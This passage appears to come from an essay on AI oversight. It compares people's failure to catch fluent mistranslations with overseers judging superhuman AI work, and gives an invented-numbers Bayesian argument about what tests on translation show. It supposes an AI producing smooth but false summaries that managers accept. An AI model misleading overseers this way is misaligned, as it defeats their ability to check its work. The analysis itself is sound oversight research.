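A second version of the objection is that overseers can learn more about an AI system's work than translation users can learn about a translation. An overseer usually shares a language with the system, and may follow part of its work or have it explained in steps, as the exam participants did when they asked their assistant about one fact at a time. The tenant recognises only the names and figures in the message.

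She can also check some of the translation herself. A dictionary would tell her that *nie* is Polish for "not", and she could then ask why the English left it out. This works for a short message and a conspicuous word. An overseer who checks individual steps of an argument is doing something similar, and both checks get weaker as the meaning depends more on how the parts fit together.

### From the easier problem to the harder one

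Even if people cannot catch errors in translation, where the errors are accidents and experts can mark them, they will not necessarily fail with superhuman AI. That would follow only if translation were easier in every respect that matters and the people and aids were comparable. The first condition fails for AI work that can be tested. The second is doubtful because most of the evidence comes from volunteers and paid members of the public who had little training and nothing at stake, while a company could choose its overseers carefully and train them for months. The professional translators who rated believability without seeing the original did much better than chance.

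Failure on translation is stronger evidence against an oversight method than success is evidence for it, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose researchers give a new method a 30% chance of working on untestable AI outputs. If it does work there, they think it has a 90% chance of also helping people judge translations, since that problem is easier. If it doesn't, they think it still has a 50% chance of helping with translation. If the method then fails on translation, the chance that it works on untestable AI outputs falls from 30% to about 8%. If it succeeds, the chance rises only to about 44%.

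Failure on translation is more informative than success because good methods should pass an easier test. But this assumes that a method that works for overseeing AI has a 90% chance of also helping with translation. A method that works by running the code might have only a 50% chance, the same as a useless method. Failure on translation would then be no evidence against it, and the estimated chance that it works for overseeing AI would stay at 30%.

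The results therefore have to be judged one by one. Error highlights failed with outbound users, but that is a poor guide to how they would work for overseers who can read the AI system's English. Readers' acceptance of smooth mistranslations is a better guide to how managers will treat a smooth but false summary of a file they haven't opened. The French listening game is harder to apply. Players with basic French seemed to learn only a general distrust of the system, even though they soon found out whether each answer was wrong. An overseer of a system that plans over months would get that feedback late or never, and might not learn even a general distrust.
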